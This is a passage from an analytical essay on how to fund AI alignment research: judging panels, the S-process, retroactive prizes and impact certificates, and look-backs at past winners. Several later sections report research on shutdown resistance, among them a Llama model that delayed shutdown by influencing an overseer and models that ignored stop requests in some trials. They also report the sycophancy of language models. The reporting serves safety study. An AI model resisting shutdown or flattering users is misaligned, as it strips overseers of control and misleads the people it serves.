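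Averaging also favours entries that no judge dislikes. An entry that one judge scores 9 and another scores 2 will lose to an entry that both score 6. If the low score was a mistake, adding a third judge will probably correct it. If it reflects a different view of AI, work that may be excellent on one of the two views will keep losing.

Requiring consensus is even harsher. Suppose two of the four real contributions matter only if AI develops as one judge expects, and the other two only if it develops as the other judge expects. Suppose also that the funder takes both possibilities seriously enough to want all four. Each judge passes 80% of the real contributions that fit their own expectations and 10% of the others, the same rate as for empty entries.

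| Rule | Real awards | False awards | Precision | Break-even value of a real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges must approve | 0.3 | 2.0 | 14% | 7.1 awards |
| Either judge can approve | 3.3 | 37.2 | 8% | 12.4 awards |
| Two judges from each camp, and either pair can approve | 2.6 | 3.9 | 40% | 2.5 awards |

The consensus rule now rejects more than nine-tenths of the real contributions. Letting either judge champion an entry recovers most of them, but also means funding everything that either judge wrongly likes. The last rule does much better, because judges who share an outlook check each other's mistakes and don't need to persuade the other camp. But it requires four judges, who would need a total of 480 hours to read all 200 entries at 36 minutes each. A funder could save most of that time by using the four judges only after a first screen.

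The NeurIPS organisers used a version of the champion rule for the papers in their 2021 experiment. They accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. This let in 92 papers that the conference would otherwise have rejected, and kept out four that one committee had accepted. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the organisers accepted the papers conditionally.

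An alignment prize could let any judge fund an entry they are willing to argue will be useful, even if other judges think it is unimportant. A judge who finds a hole in the proof could still block funding, because others can check that objection. Entrants could exploit this rule by writing for the most easily impressed judge. Capping how much money each judge can award would limit the damage, because a judge who backed weak entries would have less left for good ones.

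### The S-process

Some of the largest funders of AI safety work use a more elaborate version of this idea. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, bases its grants on a method called the S-process. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, estimating the marginal utility of funding it, or how much good an extra dollar would do there. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls as the applicant receives more money, until a further dollar would be useless. The evaluators then take turns giving money to the applicant where they think the next dollar would do the most good.

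For example, suppose Ann and Bob each have $70,000 to allocate among a theorem, a tool for monitoring AI and a new framing. Ann values the first dollar for the theorem at 10 points, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $100,000, and thinks the framing is worthless. Bob has the same curve for the framing and thinks the theorem is worthless. Both value the first dollar for the tool at 6 points, with the value of further dollars falling to zero at $60,000.

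Ann starts by funding the theorem and Bob by funding the framing. Once the theorem and the framing have each received $40,000, another dollar for either is worth 6 points to its funder, the same as the first dollar for the tool, so Ann and Bob start funding the tool too. They run out of money when the theorem and the framing have $60,000 each and the tool has $20,000, half from each of them. Ann then values another dollar at 4 points whether it goes to the theorem or the tool, and Bob values one at 4 points whether it goes to the framing or the tool.

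| Method | Theorem | Tool | Framing | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | $60,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Fund the highest average score first | $40,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Fund only what both value | $0 | $60,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Each decides without seeing the other's grants | $55,000 | $30,000 | $55,000 | $0 |

The S-process gives the most to the projects with one enthusiastic supporter and the least to the project that both judges like moderately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this result. Its *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) describes a round, with six evaluators and three funders, that favoured projects at least one evaluator was excited about over projects all the evaluators agreed on.

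Evaluators can gain by being dishonest. If Ann pretended the tool was worthless, she could put all $70,000 into the theorem and leave Bob to support the tool, which would then get $15,000. By Ann's real values, the result would be about 3% better than if she had been honest. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator for the fund four times, says people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. That is probably true of anyone who calls a popular project worthless, but it would be harder to catch someone who rated the tool 5 instead of 6.

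Lightcone Commons, a platform run by the organisation behind LessWrong, has opened the S-process to more funders. The first round has now been decided, and Mowshowitz had expected it to involve about $20 million in grants. Funders can follow evaluators they trust, choose projects themselves or do both, and those who support the same project split the cost in proportion to their giving. Evaluators can recommend any organisation without anyone else's approval, and they receive 2% of the money that funders allocate through them. The 2% pays for scarce expert time, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what funders already like. A funder who can't judge alignment research still has to decide which evaluator to follow.

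The S-process also does little about noise. If Ann were wrong about the theorem, it would still get $60,000, because nobody has to check her opinion. The number of applications makes such mistakes more likely. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round were supposed to spend 30 hours reviewing over 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their main interests. That should give them more time for the rest, but it may also leave some projects with only one informed reader.

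A prize could use the S-process by giving each judge a share of the prize money and letting the size of each award depend on how much the judges wanted to contribute. To reduce the effect of individual mistakes, it could instead give each share to a pair of judges with similar beliefs, who would average their curves before any money was allocated. The S-process would then handle the differences between pairs.

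### Finding out why judges disagree

Before choosing a method for handling disagreement, a funder needs to know whether it comes from noise or from consistent differences between judges. One simple test is to have each judge rescore ten of the same entries a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier scores. If judges disagree with themselves almost as much as with one another, most of the disagreement is noise, and the funder should average more scores. If each judge is consistent but the judges differ, the average will depend mainly on which judges the funder invited.

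The funder can also ask judges to score an entry under a stated assumption. Suppose two judges agree that a probe method would be worth 8 awards if the first dangerous AI resembles today's models, and nothing otherwise. One thinks there is a 75% chance of this and values the method at 6 awards, while the other thinks there is a 25% chance and values it at 2. Since they disagree only about the forecast, a funder who thinks the chance is 50% can value the method at 4 awards without deciding which judge assesses entries better, but the funder is then responsible for the forecast.

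Judges should write down these scores before they talk. They can then exchange facts, such as an error in a proof or an earlier paper with the same idea, and revise their scores. Keeping both sets of scores lets the funder see whether an entry lost support because someone found a flaw or because its only supporter gave in. A commenter on Sempere's first experiment pointed to research suggesting that evaluators who share information can become too conservative, because they give more weight to one another's criticism than to praise.

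If judges still disagree after that, they can break their estimates into steps. Sempere did this for the grant to Oxford researchers on AI governance, estimating the chance that someone builds AGI before 2030, that it happens in Britain, that DeepMind builds it, and that the researchers' work makes the outcome better. Using single numbers for each step, Sempere estimated that the work reduced existential risk by about 0.08 percentage points, and using ranges, by about 0.52. Readers can compare the two calculations and see that Sempere also changed one input, the estimate of how much the researchers' work would help.

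## Paying after the work is done

Waiting will settle some disagreements that a panel can't. If two judges disagree this year about whether a method will work on the next generation of models, they can check when those models arrive. Retroactive funding delays both the judging and the payment until then. Someone other than the funder has to finance the research in the meantime, betting on what the judge will think.

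### Who does the work and who takes the risk

Suppose a researcher called Dana wants to test whether referees of AI debates make more mistakes as the debaters improve. The project will take three months and cost $8,000. Under retroactive funding, it would go roughly like this:

1. A funder announces that in two years it will pay for good work on supervising AI, and names a judge.
2. Dana does the work, living on savings or on money from an investor, who gets a share of any later payment.
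3. Dana publishes the results, and other researchers repeat the experiment, criticise it, build on it or ignore it.
4. The judge looks at the work and at everything that has happened since, and decides what it is worth.
5. The funder pays that amount to Dana and the investor, according to their shares. If the judge thinks the work is worth nothing, the investor loses the $8,000.

With an ordinary grant, the funder would have lost that money. OscarD calls paying up front push funding and paying afterwards pull funding. One reason to prefer pull funding is that applicants know things about their chances that they can't credibly convey to a stranger. An investor who has worked with Dana may know that the experiment will probably succeed, and can fund it on that basis. Small projects benefit most, because a large funder can't practically investigate hundreds of them, but people who already know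 the researchers can assess their projects.

Some people want large alignment funders to work this way. When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for $40 million in grants in 2025, a reader asked whether it had considered promising to reward useful progress afterwards instead. The reader argued that a funder could then pay a lot for unlikely successes, which would avoid discouraging ambitious work.

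### Impact certificates and the first markets

Christiano proposed a way to trade this kind of credit in 2014. Someone who had done something good would issue a certificate for it, and a donor would buy the certificate instead of giving to a charity. Owning a certificate for a theorem gives nobody control over the theorem, which stays free for everyone to use. The owner holds only the credit for it, and can sell that credit to a later buyer. (A market therefore needs a public record of who owns what, or a researcher could sell the same credit twice.)

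Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tested the idea in 2023 with Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. According to his *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* (2023), he and the company promised at least $20,000 in retroactive grants for forecasting-related projects, and investors funded 18 projects that they thought judges might want to buy. The people running each project set a minimum price, and an auction decided what investors paid for a share. Six months later, five judges, including Alexander, estimated what each project was worth.

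Pricing was hard. One founder sold all the credit for a project too cheaply, and another set such a high price that the project raised nothing. Investors put in about $34,000. About $8,000 of this, nearly all from a relative of the founder, went to subsidising bets on an existing prediction market, which the judges apparently didn't much want. Investors spent the other $26,000 on projects that the judges valued at between $21,000 and $31,000. That is respectable for a first attempt, but it doesn't suggest that investors were better than an ordinary grantmaker at choosing projects.

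The test did move risk from the funder to the investors. One participant raised $540 from investors and promised code, models, data and a paper, but got distracted and delivered none of them, so the loss fell on the investors.

But the judges could not wait long enough to see most of the results. One judge valued a project at $50,000 when it consisted of design mock-ups and some code for a market in impact certificates. When someone objected, the judge explained that the project had a 5–10% chance of being worth more than $1 million. The critic found this more reasonable but pointed out that the value was still mostly a forecast, which seemed contrary to judging retroactively. The judge had followed the rule to value an unfinished project by its current state and what that state suggested about its future.

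Alexander faced the same complaint about a project that had taught a class of sixty people about effective altruism. He had expected a few people to turn up once and drift away, so a year-long class looked to him like a great success. One reader thought it close to parody for a panel of rationalists to value the teaching so highly without seeing what became of the students. Alexander replied that a student might invent a vaccine in twenty years, but a test run couldn't last that long. He compared the judges to investors who buy shares in a young company from its earliest backers, long before anyone knows how it will do.

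That is a fair defence of a test run, but it is worrying for alignment. With a class, someone could at least follow the students' careers eventually. An alignment funder who pays after six months, or even two years, would usually be relying on a forecast too, because the price would depend on the judge's estimate of the same future usefulness that nobody could measure at the start.

### What should a success cost?

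Later markets were larger. Manifund, a funding website that grew out of Manifold Markets, lists six rounds it has run through an impact market, with 240 projects in total. Twelve of the projects came from Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. The biggest round had 86 projects and came from Alexander's 2024 grants programme. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* explains that Alexander evaluated all the applications, gave direct grants to some, and let the rest enter the market. The projects ranged from a game that tests whether people can recognise an AI to a study of an American shipping law. Several funds, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, expressed interest in paying for successes a year later. Investors would receive their winnings as charitable dollars, which they could give away but not keep.

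Alexander proposed that these funders work out what they would have paid in advance and adjust for the risk. If a fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 once the conference has gone well. An investor who spends $20,000 on each such conference will break even on average, since the fund will pay $40,000 for half of them and nothing for the rest. To make a profit, the investor has to be better than the fund at predicting which ones will succeed.

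The rule depends on the judge remembering the risk accurately. After a good conference, a judge may feel that success was always 80% likely, and so pay only $25,000. The investor would then lose an average of $7,500 on each conference, despite having judged the odds correctly. Alignment funders would find the rule even harder to apply, because nobody knows the original chance of success.

Another critic objected to paying what a success is worth. Suppose a result will certainly succeed, costs $20,000 to produce, and is worth $200,000 to the funder. With an ordinary grant, the funder spends $20,000 and has $180,000 left for other work. If it pays the full value afterwards, the researcher and investors receive that $180,000 instead.

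Alexander's rule avoids this if funders apply it properly, because a funder that would have granted $20,000 in advance to a project certain to succeed pays $20,000 afterwards. The funder in the 2024 round also had a chance to pick out the obvious bargains before any investor saw them. But Manifund's own explanation of certificates included a foundation that paid what it thought the finished project was worth, so an investor could reasonably have been unsure which price to expect, and few people will finance two years of research with that uncertainty.

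### Prizes for corrigibility

Harms's Corrigibility Research Fund pays retroactively without a market. Harms gave the first $27,000 to six researchers in July 2026, mainly to practise the process and build interest, and announced a second round of $48,000 on 30 September. Harms wrote that the two rounds rewarded about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams, which works out at about $3,000 per researcher, and hoped to give out more than $60,000 in December. Researchers don't have to apply. Harms watches the places where corrigibility research appears, and anyone can suggest work by email.

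Harms has several reasons for relying heavily on prizes. Finished work is easier to judge than a plan, researchers don't have to write applications, and the announcements bring attention to good ideas. Prizes may also buy more research per dollar, because many people will think about corrigibility in the hope of winning, but that saving comes partly from the unpaid work of those who don't win. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026), Harms sees a good chance that many grantees won't deliver much of importance, a risk that retroactive prizes avoid by paying for work only after it has been judged.

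Some of the winning research was several years old, so it can't have been motivated by prizes from a fund that didn't exist yet. The prizes can affect only future work, and only if researchers expect more of them. Harms would like them to become "regular, predictable, and large", but *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (Harms, 2026) warns that the fund's long-term existence isn't guaranteed. A researcher who thinks the fund has a 50% chance of surviving until 2028 should value its 2028 prizes at half their stated size.

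The awards are also a poor guide to what corrigibility research is worth. Harms passed over some of the most important thinkers on the subject, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth, because a modest budget would do more for active researchers who weren't already well established. Nobody at MIRI, where Harms works, can win an award, however good their work is. The fund is also unlikely to support research that doesn't fit current machine learning, or theory too esoteric to interest someone like Joe Carlsmith. These rules are sensible for a small fund, but an investor who correctly judged the importance of the most influential early papers on corrigibility and bought the credit for them would have earned nothing.

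The fund depends on the judgment of one person, Harms, who wrote in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026) that this was a first attempt at grantmaking. Harms has tried to limit the effect of personal taste by setting aside prize money for a critic and promising to consider work that attacks the fund's favoured approach.

The most useful rule may be that good work can win more than once, including in later years. Harms could give a promising paper a few thousand dollars now and much more in 2028 if other researchers have built on it by then. The fund can't take money back if a paper turns out to be wrong, but it can keep the first payment small.

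### What a year or two can show

Waiting helps most with judging correctness, because it gives other researchers time to check a proof, repeat an experiment and publish an objection. If a funder had waited until August 2026 to reward the hopeful interpretation of Evans's experiment with insecure code, it would have seen Qi's result first and could have paid less for the interpretation while still rewarding the experiment. Waiting can still fail, since two years would not have exposed the flaw in Kempe's proof.

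A judge can also see whether anyone has used the work, but this evidence is weaker. For example, a funder who counted users would have overrated sparse autoencoders while they were popular.

The funder would have to wait to judge future usefulness until people had built the systems the work was for, and perhaps until they had used them safely for some time. Harms hopes that everyone who contributes to a good outcome will eventually be "recognized and rewarded many times over". But researchers need income before then, and if a takeover happens, nobody will be there to pay them. Someone who expects a takeover with 50% probability should halve the value of any such reward, even before discounting it for the delay.

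So in practice, the funder can pay now or wait a year or two for somewhat better evidence. Suppose an entry has a 10% chance of being real progress. This is higher than in the contest with 200 entries, because a retroactive judge mostly considers work that people have already noticed. If the judge decides at once, the funder pays $50,000 each for 80% of the entries that are real progress and 10% of the others.

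- Expected payment for real progress: 10% × 80% × $50,000 = $4,000
- Expected payment for empty work: 90% × 10% × $50,000 = $4,500
- Total: $8,500, of which 47% goes to real progress

Now suppose that after two years the judge still accepts 80% of real entries but only 3% of the others, because critics have had time to find the flaws in those. The expected payment for empty work falls to $1,350. The total expected payment falls to $5,350, of which 75% goes to real progress.

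Paying after the work is done costs the funder more than it seems to, because somebody has to finance the work in the meantime. An investor whose money is tied up for two years will want a return, say 15% a year. At that rate, the present value of a payment due in two years is its amount divided by 1.15², or 1.3225.

| | Pay at once | Pay after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment per entry | $8,500 | $5,350 |
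| Share of money going to real progress | 47% | 75% |
| Value today to an investor who can't tell whether the entry is real | $8,500 | $4,045 |
| Value today to an investor who knows it is real | $40,000 | $30,246 |
| Value today to an investor who knows it is empty | $5,000 | $1,134 |

Dana's project costs $8,000. If the funder pays at once, even an investor who knows nothing about the subject would be willing, though barely, to finance it. If the funder waits, that investor would lose about half the money on average and would refuse. To attract that investor, the funder would have to raise the award from $50,000 to about $99,000.

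At that price, the funder spends about $132,000 for each real contribution that wins, including the cost of false awards, compared with about $106,000 if it pays at once, ignoring any interest it earns while waiting. Waiting reduces the number of false awards for each real one from about 1.1 to 0.3, so it is worth the extra money only if each false award does more than about $33,000 of harm beyond the award itself. If a false award leads someone to waste a year and $100,000, as in the earlier example, the funder should wait. It would gain less from waiting if people spent the two years building on the idea anyway.

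The last two rows of the table are more encouraging, because waiting barely discourages someone who knows a piece of work is good but makes empty work almost worthless to anyone who knows it is empty. An unscrupulous author who spent $3,000 on a polished but empty paper would make an average profit of $2,000 if the funder paid at once, but would lose money if the funder waited. So if well-informed investors exist, the funder can wait without doubling its awards. But a funder who could identify such people might do better to hire them as judges.

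### Investors predict the judge

Even well-informed investors have a reason to ignore what they know, because they earn money when the judge likes the work, whether or not the judge is right.

Suppose investors have noticed that a judge pays for 40% of entries that extend the judge's own published ideas, but only 5% of entries that challenge them. If each award is $50,000, paid in two years, the credit for a supportive entry is worth about $15,100 today, and the credit for a critical one about $1,900. Each entry costs $8,000 to produce, so investors will finance only the supportive one. Even an investor who believes the critic is right gains nothing by funding the critical entry. The market therefore allows the judge's biases to affect which research gets done, in addition to who wins, as in an ordinary contest.

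One reader of Alexander's results complained that the 2023 test was essentially a bet on what Alexander and his friends would like. Another suggested that the judges write a short first impression of every project before anyone invested. Investors could then have learned that the judges didn't want subsidised bets and saved the $8,000. They could also have concentrated on predicting how a project would turn out instead of guessing the judges' tastes.

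Alexander had two objections. Writing impressions of 18 projects would be easy, but one of his earlier grant rounds had attracted about 500 applications, and writing about each would take longer than judging them in the normal way. He also hoped a mature market would have many buyers with different values, so that investors could back whatever they thought was good and expect to find a buyer who agreed. Someone else proposed charging investors a fee for a first impression, so that judges would write one only when an investor thought it was worth the fee.

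Having many buyers would help if they made different mistakes. But AI safety has few grantmakers, and if many of them rely on the same researchers for advice, they could all reject an unpopular idea. Harms's money for a critic addresses this more directly. If investors believed that critical entries also had a 40% chance, they would finance them just as readily.

### Rewarding projects that might have done harm

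Retroactive funding can also encourage reckless projects. A certificate can be worth a lot if the project goes well, but its price can't fall below zero however much harm the project does. Investors therefore share in the benefits but not in the harm.

Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance of doing $100,000 of good and a 50% chance of doing $300,000 of harm. On average it does $100,000 of harm, so a careful grantmaker would refuse it. But if a retroactive funder pays $100,000 for the good outcome and nothing for the bad one, investors can expect $50,000 back on their $20,000 and would gladly finance it. In alignment, the harmful outcome might be a technique that makes AI more powerful without making it safer, or a safety method that seems convincing but fails when a developer relies on it.

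One reply is that funders should never pay more than a project's expected value when it began, counting possible harms. A project whose expected harms outweighed its expected benefits would then earn nothing, even if it succeeded. The principle is sound, but to apply it a judge has to weigh a disaster that didn't happen, and the project's success makes that disaster seem unlikely in hindsight. The judge also has to make the kind of forecast that retroactive judging was meant to replace.

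Alternatively, investors could put down a deposit and lose it if the project does harm. A deposit of more than $60,000 would make this project unprofitable, but it would exclude most independent researchers. No deposit could cover the harm from an AI takeover, and the harm from a flawed safety method may take as long to appear as the benefits of a good one.

Funders can more easily rule out some kinds of work from the start. Harms won't fund research that seems likely to accelerate AI capabilities noticeably, and is less inclined to support work that makes corrigibility sound safer than it is, because such work might create a false sense of security. With clear exclusions, investors know what to avoid before they spend anything, but exclusions don't help when people disagree about whether a whole field does good.

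That disagreement has already come up at the corrigibility fund. A commenter argued that public progress on corrigibility is harmful until people have a reliable way to restrain whoever controls an obedient superintelligence, because a cruel or reckless group could use it to cause enormous suffering. Harms replied that societies already have some ways to limit power, and imagined requiring a group to agree on each command, or delaying commands so another body could review and block them. He admitted that these plans were immature, but thought that putting off all alignment work until someone had solved misuse would doom the futures in which wise government did emerge. He was also willing to consider rewarding a strong argument that corrigibility research is bad. That offer is admirable, but if the commenter is right, most of the fund's other prizes have rewarded harmful work, and judging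 individual papers more carefully would not fix that.

### Paying in stages

A funder can pay some of the money now and the rest later. The Longitude Prize on ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, divides £7.5 million across four stages. Teams compete to find new drug targets by using AI to search patient data for biological processes that a drug might change.

| Year | Teams paid | Amount for each team | Total |
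|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | £100,000 | £2 million |
| 2027 | 10 | £200,000 | £2 million |
| 2028 | 5 | £500,000 | £2.5 million |
| 2031 | 1 | £1 million | £1 million |

About 87% of the money goes out before anyone wins the final award, so a team without savings or investors can take part. The judges can also give a strange idea £100,000 in the first year without committing to the next £200,000. By the time they award the larger sums, they have more evidence and fewer teams to examine.

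An alignment funder could do the same with the $50,000 award. It might pay $15,000 at once if the judge accepts the entry and the other $35,000 after two years if the entry still looks good. With the same error rates as before, 64% of the money would go to real progress, compared with 47% for paying it all at once and 75% for paying it all after two years. The total award would have to be about $74,000 to persuade an uninformed investor to finance Dana's project, instead of $99,000 when all the money comes late. Dana would also receive some of the money in time to pay for a follow-up experiment.

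The comparison with the Longitude Prize fails at the last stage. Before the final award, the remaining teams test in the laboratory whether changing their proposed targets affects diseased cells. Many drugs that look promising in the laboratory still fail in patients, but medical researchers have decades of experience of how often that happens, and they can run clinical trials later. An alignment funder can make its last payment depend on a replication or on a test with the next generation of models, but it has no record of how often methods that pass such tests go on to work on much more capable systems.

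## Checking past awards against later events

A funder can keep learning from an award after it has been paid in full. Nobody yet knows whether work that won prizes in 2018 or 2023 will help with superintelligence, but critics have had time to look for errors, other researchers have built on the work or ignored it, and some winners have changed their minds.

### Two winners from 2018

In the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave $7,500 to Alexander Turner for a method called attainable utility preservation, and the same amount to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated essays. They published no reasons for either choice, so nobody can check whether the work did what they hoped. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the whole prize within a month. Readers posted several reminders, and one reader later searched Mowshowitz's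 posts for the write-up and couldn't find it.

Turner's method is meant to stop an AI from causing damage that its designers forgot to forbid. The AI loses points whenever an action changes how well it could achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room by a short route that breaks a vase, and 9 points for going around the vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer move it, paint it or fill it. If the penalty for this is 4 points, the short route is worth only 6, so the robot goes around, even though its designers gave it no rule about vases.

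In 2020 Turner and colleagues reported that the method worked in small grid-shaped worlds and in SafeLife, a more complicated game, where a single randomly generated extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects. The method has not become a standard part of training language models, and its main influence has been indirect. Turner later defined an AI's power by how well it could achieve many different goals. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved that in many simple environments the best strategy for most goals keeps options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

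The mathematics has held up better than the predictions people drew from it. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the work to trained systems by assuming that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this assumption implausible, because someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Turner has also warned against treating theorems about ideal strategies as predictions about trained systems.

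*Embedded Agency* offered a new framing, so less of it could turn out to be wrong. Most theories of rational choice treat the decision-maker as separate from the world, like someone playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant asked what changes when the decision-maker is part of the world, too small to hold a complete model of it and able to alter itself. Garrabrant later developed two mathematical frameworks, and Demski is still working on how a system can trust a more capable successor. The framing has led to further work, although much of it is their own. Neither framework has yet produced a safety method that developers use.

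### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Elliott Thornley's winning entry from 2023 has a much fuller record. According to AI Alignment Awards, the judge, Soares, liked that Thornley split the shutdown problem into separate assumptions and argued about which of them a designer could give up. Soares wanted more on what happens when an agent breaks the usual axioms of rational choice, and called the entry "a great start". His reasons are mostly about understanding the problem, and he did not predict that the proposed solution would work.

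The theorems concern an AI that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, if the AI prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. If it prefers what happens after shutdown, it will try to get the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, and the slightest improvement to either outcome makes it prefer that one.

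Thornley published the theorems in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Thorstad, a critic, accepts the proof but disputes what it shows about catastrophe. An AI that would prefer to keep running may change its mind when people urgently ask it to stop, because the request is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. One of the six assumptions is that the AI cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of the consequences, but an AI with some respect for people's wishes would also care about the tampering itself. The theorem's relevance therefore depends on how much future systems will respect such requests, which the funder didn't know in 2023.

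### The proposed solution

Thornley's (2025) solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, is to give up the assumption that the AI can rank every pair of outcomes. Without that assumption, making one option slightly better doesn't have to create a preference for it. In the paper's example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

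Thornley wants an AI to have no preference between lifetimes of different lengths. It should care how well it does in a life of a given length, but choose at random between a short life and a long one. Given some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an AI will never give up anything to change when it is shut down. In a question from a later experiment, an AI is writing a speech and can spend some effort on making a late shutdown more likely.

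| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend effort to change them | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An AI that maximises its expected score will give up some of the speech's quality to get the extra time. Thornley's AI won't, because doing so makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

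John Wentworth, one of the three senior judges, thought the entry excellent and tried to refute it. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine two friends who share a pizza and trade it only when both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy, so one vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. If they agreed in advance to drop some of these vetoes, they could end up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both would prefer. They would then behave like one person with a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an AI with gaps in its preferences has the same reason to fill them. They conclude that alignment can't rely on such gaps unless somebody finds a way round the argument.

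Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, says that their claim is false. The paper gives a rule under which an AI never picks a plan that is worse than another it could have chosen earlier, and proves that an AI following this rule avoids foreseeable losses without filling all the gaps. Thornley adds that an AI can also avoid losses by making a plan and sticking to it. These replies show that a stable AI of this kind is possible, but not that training will produce one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that training might fill the gaps.

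Soares expected Maximilian Snyder's impossibility proof, another winning entry from the same contest, to be useful for analysing proposed solutions, because each would have to break one of Snyder's two rules. He was right in at least one case. Thornley's approach escapes the proof by breaking the first rule, and the AI sometimes does its job worse as a result. For example, an AI that ignores the chance of shutdown might average the values with and without shutdown, and so score Snyder's four actions, A to D, at 5, 3.5, 2.5 and 6. It prefers D to A, A to B and B to C, so its preferences no longer run in a circle. But it now picks D over C, even though shutdown is 90% likely either way and C is worth more than twice as much on average (4.5 against 2.0).

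### Training experiments

In the entry, Thornley called the proposed training method speculative. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues turned it into a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length, and tried it on simple agents. Suppose an agent has chosen the long life three times and the short one once. With a discount of 0.9, it gets 0.9 times the normal reward if it next chooses the long life, and about 1.1 times if it chooses the short one. Because the agent can't see its earlier choices, it can't simply alternate, so it does best by choosing at random.

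Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied this reward to more capable agents and to two small language models. They trained the language models on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about lives of different lengths, then tested the models on new tasks. These included 500 questions of a different kind, like the one about the speech.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
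|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing the longer life | 99.5% | 49% | 79% | 50% |
| Average chance of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The second and third rows are the most encouraging, because nobody had trained the models on that kind of question. But Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when that would have improved its work with no downside. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%, which is still far too often for the training to serve as a safeguard.

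The agents collected coins in a grid and could press a button for more time. On new grids they collected 74% of the coins available in the time they had chosen, compared with 64–67% for agents with an ordinary reward. Thorstad objects that this measure can give a perfect score to an agent that collects few coins. If a short run allows 1 coin and a long one 99, a perfectly neutral agent averages 50 and scores 100%, while an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 99. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test. They also hope that this kind of neutrality is easier to train than good values, but they haven't tested this, and the proposal can serve as a fallback only if they are right.

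Thornley co-authored both training studies, so they show that the idea can be tested but give little evidence about whether other researchers have taken it up independently. Thornley also helped to measure how current models respond to requests to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven models always complied, and the worst refused or carried on in 11.7% of trials on one set of tasks. This supports the judges' view that the problem was worth working on, but it doesn't test Thornley's solution.

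### Tests written by AI

The prize for Ethan Perez and colleagues is easier to check, because some of the systems their work was meant for now exist. They had used language models to write 154 sets of questions for testing other models, and human checkers agreed with 90–100% of the answer labels. The tests showed, among other things, that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them. Richard Ngo, the judge who commented, thought the tests were limited but that the paper "gets the ball rolling" on automating such work.

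Ngo was right about both. In 2023 a blogger called nostalgebraist ran the flattery test on OpenAI's base models, which hadn't been trained to act as chatbots, and found no tendency to flatter at any size. So the trend was less general than it had looked, as with several winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize. But automated testing spread, and in 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model tests another through whole conversations instead of single questions.

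Flattery also became a real problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and said afterwards that its release process had included no specific test for this. Perez and colleagues had published such a test more than two years earlier. A judge in 2023 could have correctly forecast that flattery would matter in later systems, but would have been wrong to forecast that the published test would prevent the problem, because a test helps only if developers use it.

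### Reviews of whole funds

Individual histories are weak evidence of how often a funder is right. In 2021 Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants made in 2018–19 by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. Sempere searched the web and two forums for each grantee, without contacting anyone, and compared what turned up with what the fund had hoped for.

| Result | Grants | Money |
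|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met expectations. If all six unknown grants had also succeeded, the share would be 74%. A single email to each of those six grantees might have narrowed this range considerably. Sempere's method takes little effort and includes failures, but it measures success against the fund's own expectations, so a fund with low expectations will score well.

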